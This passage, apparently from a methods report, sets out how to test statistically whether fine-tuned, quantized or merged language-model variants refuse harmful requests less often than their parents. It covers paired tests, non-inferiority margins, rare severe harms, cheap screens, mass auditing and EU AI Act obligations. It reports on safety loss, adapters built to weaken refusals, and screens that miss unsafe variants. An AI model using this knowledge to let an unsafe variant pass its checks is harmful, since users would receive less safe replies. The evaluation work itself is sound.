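Going 1.96 standard errors either way gives a 95% interval of −14.1 to −6.4. Kaya calculated the interval by repeatedly resampling the prompts and got almost the same result, −14.0 to −6.2.

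McNemar's test (1947) ignores the 333 prompts on which the models agreed. If the two models were equally compliant overall, each changed label would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. A split of 54 to 13 or a more lopsided one would occur in about one in two million sets of 67 tosses. The exact version of the test calculates this probability from the binomial distribution, so it remains valid when few labels change. Kübler and colleagues use a one-sided version that tests only for worsening, which makes a real loss easier to detect. A tester who uses that version has to choose it before looking at the results.

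### What a harmless change does to the labels

Kaya used 8-bit builds as null variants. When the test supplied the start of a compliant reply, the 8-bit builds of the three models gave exactly the same text as the original for 8%, 35% and 7% of the 562 prompts. The label changed for 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts, but the rate of harmful replies shifted by about one percentage point or less in each model, and none of these shifts was significant.

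For Llama-3.2-3B, those percentages mean that the 8-bit build gave harmful replies to about 25 requests that the original had handled safely, and safe replies to about 32 that the original had answered harmfully. Reporting only the 25 would look like evidence of a serious regression.

Churn alone can't establish that a variant is less safe. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (2024) proposed treating changed answers, which it calls flips, as a sign of damage that average accuracy hides. Kübler and colleagues disagree. One of their compressed versions of Llama-3.1-8B changed the score on 8.7% of questions and lost no accuracy, while another changed 9.0% and lost 0.8 points, a drop that chance would produce about once in 60,000 tries. Churn may still matter to anyone who relies on the model's answer to a particular request, such as a helpline that has checked the model's reply to a caller in crisis.

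The normal amount of churn varies between tests, so testers need to run a null variant on their own prompts. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) studied a method that speeds up a model by having a smaller one draft its text. In theory, this leaves the output unchanged. The wording changed in 9.3% of 2,859 replies, but the safety label changed in only 0.35%. Kaya's churn was probably higher because supplying the start of a compliant reply left many replies close to the boundary between complying and refusing.

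An 8-bit build is a reasonable null variant, but it could have a real effect. One of Kaya's 8-bit builds in llama.cpp complied 2.8 points less often than its original, although the difference wasn't significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Someone testing a fine-tune can use an 8-bit copy of the parent as the null variant to measure how much labels shift after a nearly harmless change. This doesn't measure how a new writing style affects the judge.

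### Why pairing saves prompts

Comparing two models prompt by prompt removes most of the noise that comes from some prompts being harder to refuse than others. When the shift is small, the 95% interval extends either side of it by about

1.96 × √(churn / n)

If the tester ignores the pairing and treats the two rates as independent, each near p, it extends by

1.96 × √[2p(1 − p) / n]

The table compares the two for a churn of 10% and a compliance rate of 30%.

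| Prompts | Paired | Unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±8.8 points | ±18.0 points |
| 440 (the size of SORRY-Bench) | ±3.0 points | ±6.1 points |
| 2,000 | ±1.4 points | ±2.8 points |

An unpaired comparison would need 4.2 times as many prompts to be equally precise. Singh found the same overall factor across 1,707 published comparisons of compressed models with their originals, although it ranged from 2.3 to 14.7 between benchmarks. Pairing helps less as churn grows. In this example, it would add no precision if a fine-tune changed 42% of the labels, because two unrelated models with 30% compliance rates would differ that often.

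Fifty prompts are too few, even with pairing. With 10% churn, about five labels would change. If all five went from refusal to compliance, the variant would be 10 points worse, but the two-sided McNemar test would give a p-value of 2/32, or about 6%, above the usual 5% threshold. Small tests can detect only large changes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) compared nine new models with their predecessors on 40 scenarios. Misconduct rose in four of the new models, but the paper bases its claim of regression on the two largest increases, 14.9 and 22.8 points.

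Related prompts provide less information than the same number of separate ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that allowing for related questions could triple the standard error of a benchmark score. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the factor by which a tester has to increase the number of prompts:

1 + (m − 1) × ICC

m is the average number of prompts in a group, and ICC is the correlation between changes within a group. For example, rewording 22 requests in 20 ways each produces 440 prompts. With an ICC of 0.3, the factor is 6.7, so the 440 prompts give about as much information as 66 independent ones.

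Testers can also save effort by dropping prompts whose label hardly ever changes, since these add almost nothing to McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Without those questions, the test would still have included 86% to 89% of the answers that changed in two compressed versions. Dropping prompts is riskier in a safety test, because the prompts that a parent always refuses include the most blatantly harmful requests, and the shortened test would not detect a fine-tune that starts answering them.

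### "No significant difference" and "no worse"

A variant can pass a test for significant differences just because the sample is small. To show that a variant is no worse than its parent, the tester needs a test that the variant fails unless there is enough evidence in its favour. Drug regulators have used such tests for decades. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes two kinds. A non-inferiority comparison shows that a new treatment is not worse than the old one by more than a margin. An equivalence comparison shows that it is neither worse nor better by more than the margin.

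Let Δ be the margin, and let a positive shift mean more harmful compliance. The variant is

- non-inferior if the upper end of the interval is below Δ
- equivalent if the whole interval lies between −Δ and Δ

The agency uses 95% intervals, while Kaya and Singh use 90% intervals. If a variant's true shift equals the margin, it has a 5% chance of passing a non-inferiority test with a 90% interval, instead of 2.5% with a 95% interval. The table applies Kaya's margin of 5 points to four results for 4-bit builds. The interval in the last row is calculated from the counts above.

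| Test | Shift | 90% interval | Significantly different? | Equivalent? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, start supplied, judge model | 0.0 | −3.0 to +3.0 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B, start supplied, human labels | +0.7 | −9.1 to +10.7 | No | No | No |
| Qwen3-4B, start supplied, human labels | −4.0 | −10.8 to +0.3 | No | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts, judge model | −10.3 | −13.5 to −7.0 | Yes | No | Yes |

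The first three results are all "not significant", but they support different conclusions. In the second row, the build could be anywhere from 10 points worse than its original to 9 points better. A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested models inside ReAct, a program that has a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. ReAct's effect on the models' overall safety score was statistically significant but smaller than the paper's margin of 2 points.

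Non-inferiority is normally the right standard for harmful requests, because few people would object to a variant that complies with fewer of them. The tester then needs a second non-inferiority test for over-refusal. If that test used the same margin, the Llama build in the last row would fail it, because its refusals of jailbreak-style harmless requests rose by 5.7 points, with a 95% interval of 1.4 to 10.0.

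Makers of compressed models rarely meet this standard even for general quality. Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original and found none with a numerical margin stated in advance.

For a variant that is truly as safe as its parent, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing a non-inferiority test is about

n = churn × (1.645 + 0.842)² / Δ²

where 1.645 comes from the 90% interval and 0.842 from the 80% chance of passing.

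| Churn | Margin of 5 points | Margin of 2 points | Margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 120 | 770 | 3,100 |
| 10% | 250 | 1,550 | 6,200 |
| 20% | 500 | 3,100 | 12,400 |

Singh gives this formula for equivalence. But an equivalent variant must be shown to be neither worse nor better than its parent by more than the margin. Having to pass on both sides lowers its chance of passing from 80% to 60%, and getting back to 80% takes about 39% more prompts. Testing a variant that is slightly worse than its parent also takes more prompts. If it is truly 1 point worse and the margin is 2 points, it is only 1 point from failing, so the tester needs about as many prompts as for a 1-point margin.

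### Choosing the margin

The margin should reflect how much extra harm the user of a model would accept. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses 2 percentage points, judged to be the smallest difference that could affect a decision to deploy a model. It also notes that this difference means something different for a model that is safe 98% of the time than for one that is safe 70% of the time. For a chatbot that receives 1,000 harmful requests a year, a 2-point margin allows up to 20 more harmful replies a year. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the replies would help people do.

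The European Medicines Agency advises against choosing a margin because it is achievable. If no feasible trial could rule out a difference that matters, it says, the applicant should admit this. A tester who started from the available prompts would be going against that advice. With SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts and 10% churn, the smallest margin that an equally safe variant has an 80% chance of meeting is 3.7 points, so the tester might settle on 4.

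Choosing the margin after the test is even worse. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports the smallest margin each result would have met, but notes that these figures only rule out larger effects and do not establish equivalence.

The agency also warns that an insensitive trial makes two treatments look more alike than they are. This works against the manufacturer in an ordinary drug trial but helps a worse drug pass a non-inferiority trial. Similarly, a judge that misses harmful replies, a short length limit or prompts that both models always refuse can help a less safe variant pass.

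A positive control guards against this. The tester runs a model known to be less safe, such as a published "uncensored" fine-tune of the same parent, and checks that the test detects the difference. Such models usually differ from their parents by tens of points, so this check catches only a very insensitive test. For a stricter check, the tester can replace a random 5% of the parent's saved replies with the uncensored model's replies and see whether the test still detects a difference.

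### Rare and severe harms

A margin on the average gives little protection against rare harms. If a parent gives useful advice on nerve agents for 0.1% of requests, a 2-point margin would let a variant do so 21 times as often. Pooling different harms can hide even larger increases. If a fine-tune went from answering none of the ten requests in one SORRY-Bench category to answering six, the overall rate would rise by only 1.4 points.

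Severe harms therefore need their own prompts and a much smaller margin. If a variant gives no harmful replies to n independent prompts, the upper 95% limit on its true rate of harmful replies is roughly 3/n once n is reasonably large. Having no harmful replies on 300 prompts therefore rules out rates above about 1%, and ruling out rates above 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts. A SORRY-Bench category has ten prompts, which puts the limit at 26%, so a clean result in one category is very weak evidence of safety.

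Nobody is likely to write 3,000 distinct requests about nerve agents, and rewordings of the same few requests provide less evidence. For the worst harms, a developer may reasonably skip the statistical test and hold back a variant after one confirmed harmful reply that the parent doesn't give on repeated attempts.

Testing more categories separately makes false alarms more likely. With a significance test at the 5% level for each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories, about two will give a false alarm on average even if nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues deal with this by finding the largest fall on any benchmark, relative to its noise, and comparing it with simulations of how large the largest fall would be by chance. In non-inferiority testing, requiring a variant to pass in every category makes it more likely that an equally safe variant will fail. If such a variant has an 80% chance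 of passing in each of five categories, and the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing in all five.

### Several replies to each prompt

Most people run chat models with some randomness, so a test with one reply per prompt at temperature zero may not represent the replies they see. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour under test. A model that complies with a request 30% of the time at its normal temperature might refuse every time at zero.

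Collecting several replies to each prompt is better than collecting one, as long as the tester treats the prompt as the unit of analysis, because 20 replies to each of 50 prompts are not 1,000 independent results. In the extreme case, where each model always does the same thing with a given prompt and churn is 10%, the correct 95% interval is still about ±9 percentage points, but counting the replies as 1,000 independent results would give ±2.

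The correct method is to calculate each model's compliance rate on each prompt, subtract one rate from the other, and find the average and standard error of the differences. McNemar's test no longer applies, because the differences can be fractions. A permutation test serves a similar purpose. It randomly swaps the parent's and variant's scores within each prompt to estimate how large a shift chance would produce.

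Extra replies reduce the noise from sampling but not the noise from the choice of prompts. In Miller's example, where the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, a second reply cuts the variance of a model's score by a third and four replies cut it by half, but the cut can never exceed two thirds. The benefit is often larger when the tester also pairs the models. Wang (2025) reports in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that a test with 164 programming problems can typically distinguish two models that differ by 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over many replies lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

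Much of the churn between a model and its variant can come from sampling alone. When Kaya sampled from the 16-bit Llama-3.2-3B twice, the two runs disagreed on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the 16-bit model and a run of the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%.

### One model or a whole recipe

Comparing one variant with its parent supports a conclusion about that variant only. That is enough for somebody who downloads a fine-tune. But a firm that plans to retrain its model every month, or a researcher who claims that one training method is safer than another, needs a conclusion about the training recipe. One comparison can't support that, because a second run of the same recipe could turn out differently. Fraser and colleagues got scores between 0.73 and 0.82 from one recipe by changing the random seed.

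In a test of a claim about a recipe, each training run counts as one observation. A firm might train five fine-tunes with different seeds, compare each with the parent, and find shifts of +1, +4, −2, +3 and +5 points. The average is +2.2, with a 95% interval of −1.2 to +5.6. That interval extends past a margin of 5 points, so the firm can't yet claim that its recipe is safe enough. Adding prompts would make each of the five figures more precise, but only more training runs can show how much the recipe's results vary.

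The results of a quantization recipe can also vary if it uses calibration data. Singh made 4-bit builds with GPTQ and AWQ, using five different random samples from the same calibration text. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, changing the sample could reverse which method scored higher. These benchmarks tested ability rather than safety, but a claim that one method preserves refusals better than another would also need to be checked across several calibration samples.

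### Small losses over many generations

Losses within the margin add up over generations. If five generations each lose 2 points, the last is 10 points below the original. Researchers who study drug trials call this bio-creep. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that a bound on the change in one step does not limit the total change over many steps.

*SafeAnchor* (2026) argues that fine-tuning a model for one field after another compounds the loss of safety. Some fine-tunes are safer than their parents, so this doesn't always happen. But even if each generation were equally likely to improve or get worse, with a typical change of 2 points, the total change after five generations would typically be about 4.5 points.

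Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated policies for approving updates to diagnostic software. They measured how often the software detected a disease and how often it correctly cleared healthy patients, much as a safety test measures responses to harmful and harmless requests. The margin for acceptable loss was 5 points on each measure. In one simulation, every update lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two, so both fell by 1.25 points every two updates. A rule that compared each update only with the latest approved version let both measures fall well below where they started.

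Comparing only with the first version can let updates throw away later gains. For this reason, that rule did about as badly as approving everything in another simulation, where the software improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Two stricter rules, which required an update to be acceptable against every version approved so far, kept gradual losses under control. However, the rule that used only the latest version gave the best average performance in the second simulation, because it approved improvements more readily.

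A tester can get most of this protection by comparing the variant with its immediate parent, with the original chat model and, if somebody has repaired the model along the way, with the safest version in between. The comparison with the original needs its own margin. If that margin allows a total loss of 4 points, a family of models that loses 2 points per generation would fail by the third generation at the latest. If the tester has kept the older models' replies to the same prompts, there is no need to run those models again, but the tester does have to rescore the replies with the current judge.

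## How can thousands of variants be tested?

Testing 1,000 variants of one parent on the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, with five replies to each request, would require generating and judging 2,200 replies per variant, or 2.2 million in total. A test for over-refusal would add more. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports much heavier testing of each model, with 741,312 evaluations of only 26 small models, or about 28,500 per model.

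Generating and labelling 2.2 million replies would cost roughly $2,400, based on Kadadekar's records. Generating 48,603 replies from models with 1 to 7 billion weights took about 35 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor), and labelling 21,096 replies with a local judge took about 15 GPU-hours. At those speeds, 2.2 million replies would take about 3,100 GPU-hours, and Kadadekar paid $0.77 an hour to rent a processor for the larger models. Testing variants of much bigger models would cost far more.

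Human labour is harder to scale. Kaya labelled 151 pairs of replies by hand to check the judge on one quantized build. At a minute per pair, doing the same for 1,000 variants would take about 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work.

### Removing copies and checking parents

Some of the 1,000 will be the same model under another name. If two weight files have the same cryptographic hash and come with the same chat template and default settings, one safety test covers both. Hashes don't match when somebody has converted a model to another file format. They also can't show which parent a variant came from, so a tester has to compare the weights themselves to find out.

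Bin Adil and Aamir's tool, modelDNA, takes about two minutes to identify a model's parent. For a model with 7 billion weights, it reads 100 to 300 MB instead of downloading all 15 GB. In a trial on 13 models with well-documented parents, it picked the right parent out of eight candidates every time, and it reported no false match among 107 unrelated pairs. These are small samples, and a tool that wrongly matched 2.8% of unrelated pairs would still have a 5% chance of making no mistakes on 107 of them.

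The tool is less reliable at identifying how a variant was made. It labelled one light fine-tune of Llama 2 a quantized copy because the weights had hardly changed, and it can't distinguish a 4-bit build from a light fine-tune. A tester who discarded every variant labelled a copy might discard a fine-tune that had stopped refusing harmful requests. The tool also can't unpack GPTQ or AWQ files, and it can miss a merge of closely related models unless the tester names the likely source models. Given those names, it can estimate each one's share of the merge. For a merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.37, 0.35 and 0.29.

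Similar weights show that two models are related, but not which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a third related model to infer the order. Suppose each model has only two weights, with the parent at (0, 0) and two fine-tunes at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The directions from the parent to the two fine-tunes are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The directions from the fine-tune at (1, 0) to the parent and to the other fine-tune are more similar, with a cosine of 0.71. The model with the lower cosine is probably the parent.

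On 176 language models from 16 families, this rule identified the parent in 95.3% of parent-child decisions when it used one other relative, and in 99.4% when it averaged over all available relatives. The run took about 8 GPU-hours. Distinguishing parent-child pairs from sibling pairs was harder, with a balanced accuracy of 82.4%. A tester who mistook a sibling for the parent would miss any loss of safety that the two fine-tunes share. Li and colleagues scored the method against the parentage that model makers declared on Hugging Face, so some of its apparent errors may be errors in those declarations.

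### Testing a sample

The tester can then group the variants by parent, method, format and intended use. Since 1.5% of repositories account for nearly all downloads, fully testing the most used variants covers most of what people run. The tester can then test a random sample of the remaining variants in each group.

If n randomly sampled variants all pass, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the group's failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. At that failure rate, the chance that all n would pass is (1 − 3/n)^n, or about 5%. If 60 variants sampled from a group of 600 all pass, the group's failure rate could still be 5%, or about 30 models. If the test detects only 80% of regressions, the limit rises to 3 / (0.8 × 60), or 6.3%. The rule doesn't apply if the 60 variants were chosen because they were the best documented, since that isn't a random sample.

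A clean sample puts a limit on how many members of the group are unsafe, but neither it nor a good group average shows that an untested member is safe. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, fine-tuned four chat models with the same recipe on up to five kinds of harmless data. The table shows the change in average refusal rate over seven benchmarks, in percentage points.

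| Parent | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

The coding fine-tunes lost 29 points on average, but one lost almost nothing and another lost 64.5. These losses are much larger than those in most other fine-tuning studies, perhaps because they reflect missing refusals rather than harmful replies. Each figure comes from a single training run, and Fraser and colleagues showed that a new random seed alone can change the result.

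*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), however, found that refusal behaviour varies less within model families than between them, and it suggests that one model can reasonably represent its line. But its main example compares Meta's successive Llama releases, which all had safety training from the same developer, so it is weaker evidence about third-party fine-tunes. Han and Takahashi found both gains and losses among such fine-tunes with the same parent.

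### Cheap screens

A cheap screen could pick out the variants that need a full test. Output quality can't do this, because some quantized builds keep their quality while losing refusals. Kadadekar proposed looking at the wording of refusals instead. Chat models tend to refuse in stock phrases, and the builds that refused less also opened their refusals in more varied ways. The Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI) uses four features:

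- the share of refusals that begin with the most common opening
- the number of different openings, divided by the number of refusals
- how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings
- the average length of a refusal in tokens

For each feature, Kadadekar measured how far a build had moved from its baseline, in either direction, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1 across all builds. The index is a weighted sum of the four rescaled values, with more weight on features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals. A score below 0.10 counts as low risk. The GPTQ build of Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.43. The share of its refusals that used the most common opening had fallen by 33.5 percentage points, and its average refusal was 68 tokens longer.

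The index put 23 of 45 builds in the low-risk group. None of the 23 was among the ten dangerous builds, whose refusal rates had fallen by at least 11 points with little or no loss of quality. However, with only ten dangerous builds to catch, the true detection rate could be as low as 72%, the lower end of the 95% interval. Kadadekar also tuned the index on the same 45 builds. Refitting the weights with one build left out at a time gave the same result, but Kadadekar had already used all 45 to choose the features and cutoffs. Kadadekar warns that anyone using the index on other software has to recalibrate it.

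A much simpler rule, sending every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build for a full test, does about as well on these data. It would also catch all ten dangerous builds and leave 22 in the low-risk group. This rule, too, was chosen after the results were known, but it requires no replies from the builds. The index requires each build's replies to about 100 harmful prompts, and a tester who has those could simply count the refusals.

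Kadadekar also tried four measurements of the models' internal workings, and none separated dangerous builds from harmless ones. They were the model's uncertainty about its first token, the direction in its internal activity that governs refusal, the calibration of its confidence, and the rounding error in neurons that respond differently to harmful requests. Those neurons had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was true in harmless builds as well as dangerous ones. The refusal direction hardly changed in any build (its cosine with the original stayed above 0.97), even where refusals had fallen by more than 60 points. A missing chat template may have caused those falls. If so, there would have been little damage to the model to measure.

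*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) tested a way to screen LoRA adapters using only their weights. The study used 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, some with ordinary training and some designed to make the model worse. A classifier told the two kinds apart without error on 11 adapters it hadn't seen. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with attack success rates across 24 adapters.

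But all the healthy adapters came from ordinary fine-tuning, while the bad ones used to train the classifier came from DPO, a method that trains on pairs of better and worse replies. The classifier may have learned partly to recognise DPO. It failed completely on adapters made by a third method, rating them all healthier than every DPO adapter, so a hub that accepts adapters from anyone couldn't rely on it.

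*From Data to Behavior* (2026) tries to predict the damage before training starts. For one harmless dataset, it predicted that Qwen3-14B's rate of unsafe replies would rise from 40.75% to 52.1%, and the measured rate after training was 44.85%. The rate did rise, but the predicted increase was nearly three times the measured one. The method also requires access to the training data.

### Shorter tests

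Many benchmark prompts reveal little because nearly every model refuses them, or nearly every model complies. Item response theory, which exam designers use to choose questions, measures how much each prompt reveals. It gives each model an ability θ (here, roughly its tendency to respond safely) and each prompt a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The chance of a safe reply is

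P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

and the information the prompt provides about the model is

a²P(1 − P)

With a = 2, a prompt that the model handles safely half the time provides 1.0 unit of information, while one it handles safely 98% of the time provides 0.08. An adaptive test sends the most informative prompt for the current estimate of θ and updates the estimate after each reply.

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted this model to the results of up to 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. About ten adaptively chosen prompts estimated a chat model's score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or an over-refusal test with 18% to 34% less error than ten random prompts. But with 50 prompts, random selection did as well as adaptive selection or better on five of the eight benchmarks.

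*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that adaptive tests could closely reproduce the full ranking of models with at least 80% fewer prompts on five of six benchmarks. On HarmBench, though, 17 random prompts did as well as 17 chosen ones, so much of the saving there doesn't depend on how the tester picks the prompts.

Ranking models from many developers is also easier than detecting a shift of a few points between a parent and its variant. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed 25-prompt test of refusal strictness, and its typical error was about 5 points, as large as many margins. A 40-prompt test separated 99.5% of model pairs. Of the 41 pairs it couldn't separate, 24 were different versions or sizes from the same developer, which are more like the pairs a regression test compares.

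The same team also tested whether 40 prompts could detect a change in one model. They used a system prompt to tell models to be as cautious as possible, then compared each model's new ability estimate with its old one. The check detected 84% of these changes, but they were large. The median change would raise the chance of a safe reply from 50% to 84% on a prompt with a = 1.

When the instruction affected only one category of harm, overall ability hardly changed. A second statistic, which detects improbable patterns such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones, flagged 90% of those runs, at a threshold that also flags 10% of ordinary models. It might also reveal a fine-tune that has become unsafe in a single category, though the study didn't include deliberately altered fine-tunes.

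Adaptive testing sends different prompts to different models, which would lose the precision gained by pairing each variant with its parent. The tester can avoid this by running the parent once on the whole benchmark and saving its replies, so that each variant's replies can be compared with the parent's replies to the same prompts.

A tester could also predict a variant's results from those of related models. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (Tamura, Yano and colleagues, 2025) did this for 2,934 models on Hugging Face. Its method assumes that a model behaves like the models it was made from, and it gave good predictions with as few as ten graded answers per model. But it predicted scores on tests of ability, not safety. A safety regression is a case where a variant stops behaving like its parent, so a method that assumes they behave alike would tend to miss it. Such predictions could help testers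 decide which variants to test first, but not which to skip.

### False alarms

At the 5% significance level, 1,000 variants that are exactly as safe as their parent will produce about 50 false alarms. If 100 of the 1,000 are truly worse and the test catches 80 of them, the other 900 will add about 45 false alarms, so 36% of the flagged models will be no less safe than their parent.

Statisticians call the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results the false discovery rate. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The tester sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which

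p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k / m) × q

and flags the first k variants. Here q is the tolerated rate. With m = 1,000 and q = 10%, flagging 80 variants requires the 80th p-value to be at most 0.008. This stricter threshold misses more real regressions, so it suits a published list of unsafe models better than a first screen.

After a first screen, it is better to retest the flagged variants on fresh prompts. Most false alarms will disappear, because a variant flagged by chance is unlikely to be flagged again. The retest also gives a fairer estimate of each variant's loss of safety, since the first screen tends to overstate the loss for variants that cross its threshold.

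All 1,000 comparisons use the same replies from the parent. If the parent happens to refuse more often than usual during the test, every variant will look worse, and the false alarms could far exceed 50. Collecting 50 replies per request from the parent instead of five greatly reduces this risk and adds less than 1% to the total of 2.2 million replies.

### Existing audit software

Seth and colleagues' software, SafeTune, automates part of this work. Its source code is public, and it can test fine-tunes made by others. It runs seven benchmarks of harmful requests, each with its own judge, and averages the refusal rates. It reports over-refusal separately, using 1,000 harmless prompts, and checks abilities such as following instructions. It also includes methods for repairing models.

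The average can hide disagreements between benchmarks. A medical fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of HarmBench requests but only 22.1% of AdvBench requests, though the use of different judges may explain some of that gap. Seth and colleagues publish one run per model without uncertainty intervals, so anyone following their method needs to add repeated sampling and a paired comparison with the parent model.

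General benchmarks may also miss failures in a model's own field. After Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points. But on prompts about fair lending, the share of replies that cited traits such as sex or religion as reasons rose from 66.7% to 95.8%. The test probably used only 24 prompts, since these percentages match 16 and 23 replies out of 24. Testers who group variants by use can add field-specific prompts like these to the groups that need them.

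### A two-stage scheme

Suppose 100 of the 1,000 variants are exact copies. Of the remaining 900, the tester gives the 50 most used a full test of 2,200 replies each, and the other 850 a short test with one reply to each of 100 prompts. With 15% churn and a 5% significance level, the short test detects a 10-point loss about four times in five, but a 5-point loss only about one time in three.

If 85 of the 850 are truly 10 points worse, the short test will flag about 68 of them, along with about 38 false alarms. In the second stage, the tester runs the full test with fresh prompts on all 106 flagged variants and on 60 chosen at random from those that passed.

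| Step | Variants | Replies each | Total replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of the most used | 50 | 2,200 | 110,000 |
| Short test of the others | 850 | 100 | 85,000 |
| Full test of flagged variants | 106 | 2,200 | 233,200 |
| Full test of a random sample that passed | 60 | 2,200 | 132,000 |
| Total | | | 560,200 |

The retest should leave only about two of the 38 false alarms. The random sample checks for bad variants that the short test missed. In this example there are 17, and the sample has about a three-in-four chance of including at least one. If it does, the tester can lengthen the short test or lower its threshold for flagging.

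At Kadadekar's speeds, the scheme takes about 800 GPU-hours and costs about $620, a quarter of the cost of testing everything. Labelling 151 pairs of replies by hand for each of the 216 fully tested variants would take about 540 hours, compared with 2,500 for all the variants.

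## Who has to test a variant today, and what must they show?

The European Union's AI Act does not require the maker of an ordinary fine-tune, quantized build or merge to test whether the new version is less safe than its parent. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models, a category that covers most chat models, fall on the "provider", meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as placing it on the market, even if downloads are free.

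The Act doesn't specify when somebody who modifies another provider's model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk means large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs to this group. The Commission's indicative criterion for a significant change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

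This rule still appears to stand in December 2026. In May, the Commission's page had no later version of the guidelines. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the AI Act in July, postponed the rules on high-risk systems, but a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown lists no change for modifiers (*EU AI Act News*, 2026). Since 2 August, the Commission has had new powers to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). Its AI Office sent providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

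### How far below a third most variants fall

For many language models, the European Commission accepts the estimate

C ≈ 6PD

where C is the training compute in operations, P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. One of its sample models has 1.7 billion weights and saw 36 trillion tokens, which gives 3.7 × 10²³ operations. A modifier who trains all the weights would need 12 trillion tokens to reach a third of that.

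Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 14,624 question-and-answer pairs for five epochs. The table covers the same training applied to the Commission's sample model, assuming 200 tokens per pair, as well as a much smaller fine-tune and a quantized build.

| | Training tokens | Compute (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| One-third threshold | 12 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ |
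| Fine-tune on 14,624 pairs, five epochs | 15 million | 1.5 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fine-tune on 100 examples, ten epochs | 200,000 | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| Round-to-nearest quantized build | 0 | 0 |

The larger fine-tune would have to be about 800,000 times bigger to reach the threshold. The smaller one would have to be 60 million times bigger, yet full fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples left attack success rates above 52% in one of the experiments described earlier. GPTQ runs calibration text through the model, but 128 passages of 2,048 tokens would take only about 10¹⁵ operations.

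If the modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original model poses systemic risk. Reaching even the lower threshold with a model of 1.7 billion weights would require training on more than 3 trillion tokens.

The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its compute criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking. It chose the criterion to identify changes big enough to need new documentation about the model and its data. Compute is a reasonable guide to that, but it doesn't reliably predict changes in refusals, which can depend on the training data or on the rounding errors in one build.

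### Gaps and exceptions

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's briefing, points out that evidence other than compute could also show a significant change. On that reading, a small fine-tune that removed the safeguards of a systemic-risk model might make its maker a provider, because it changed the systemic risk. The European Commission's FAQ is narrower, saying that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the compute. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

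Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't say whether successive changes by the same modifier are counted together. This matters to a firm that keeps retraining on a very large scale, but a hobbyist would need hundreds of thousands of ordinary fine-tunes to reach a third.

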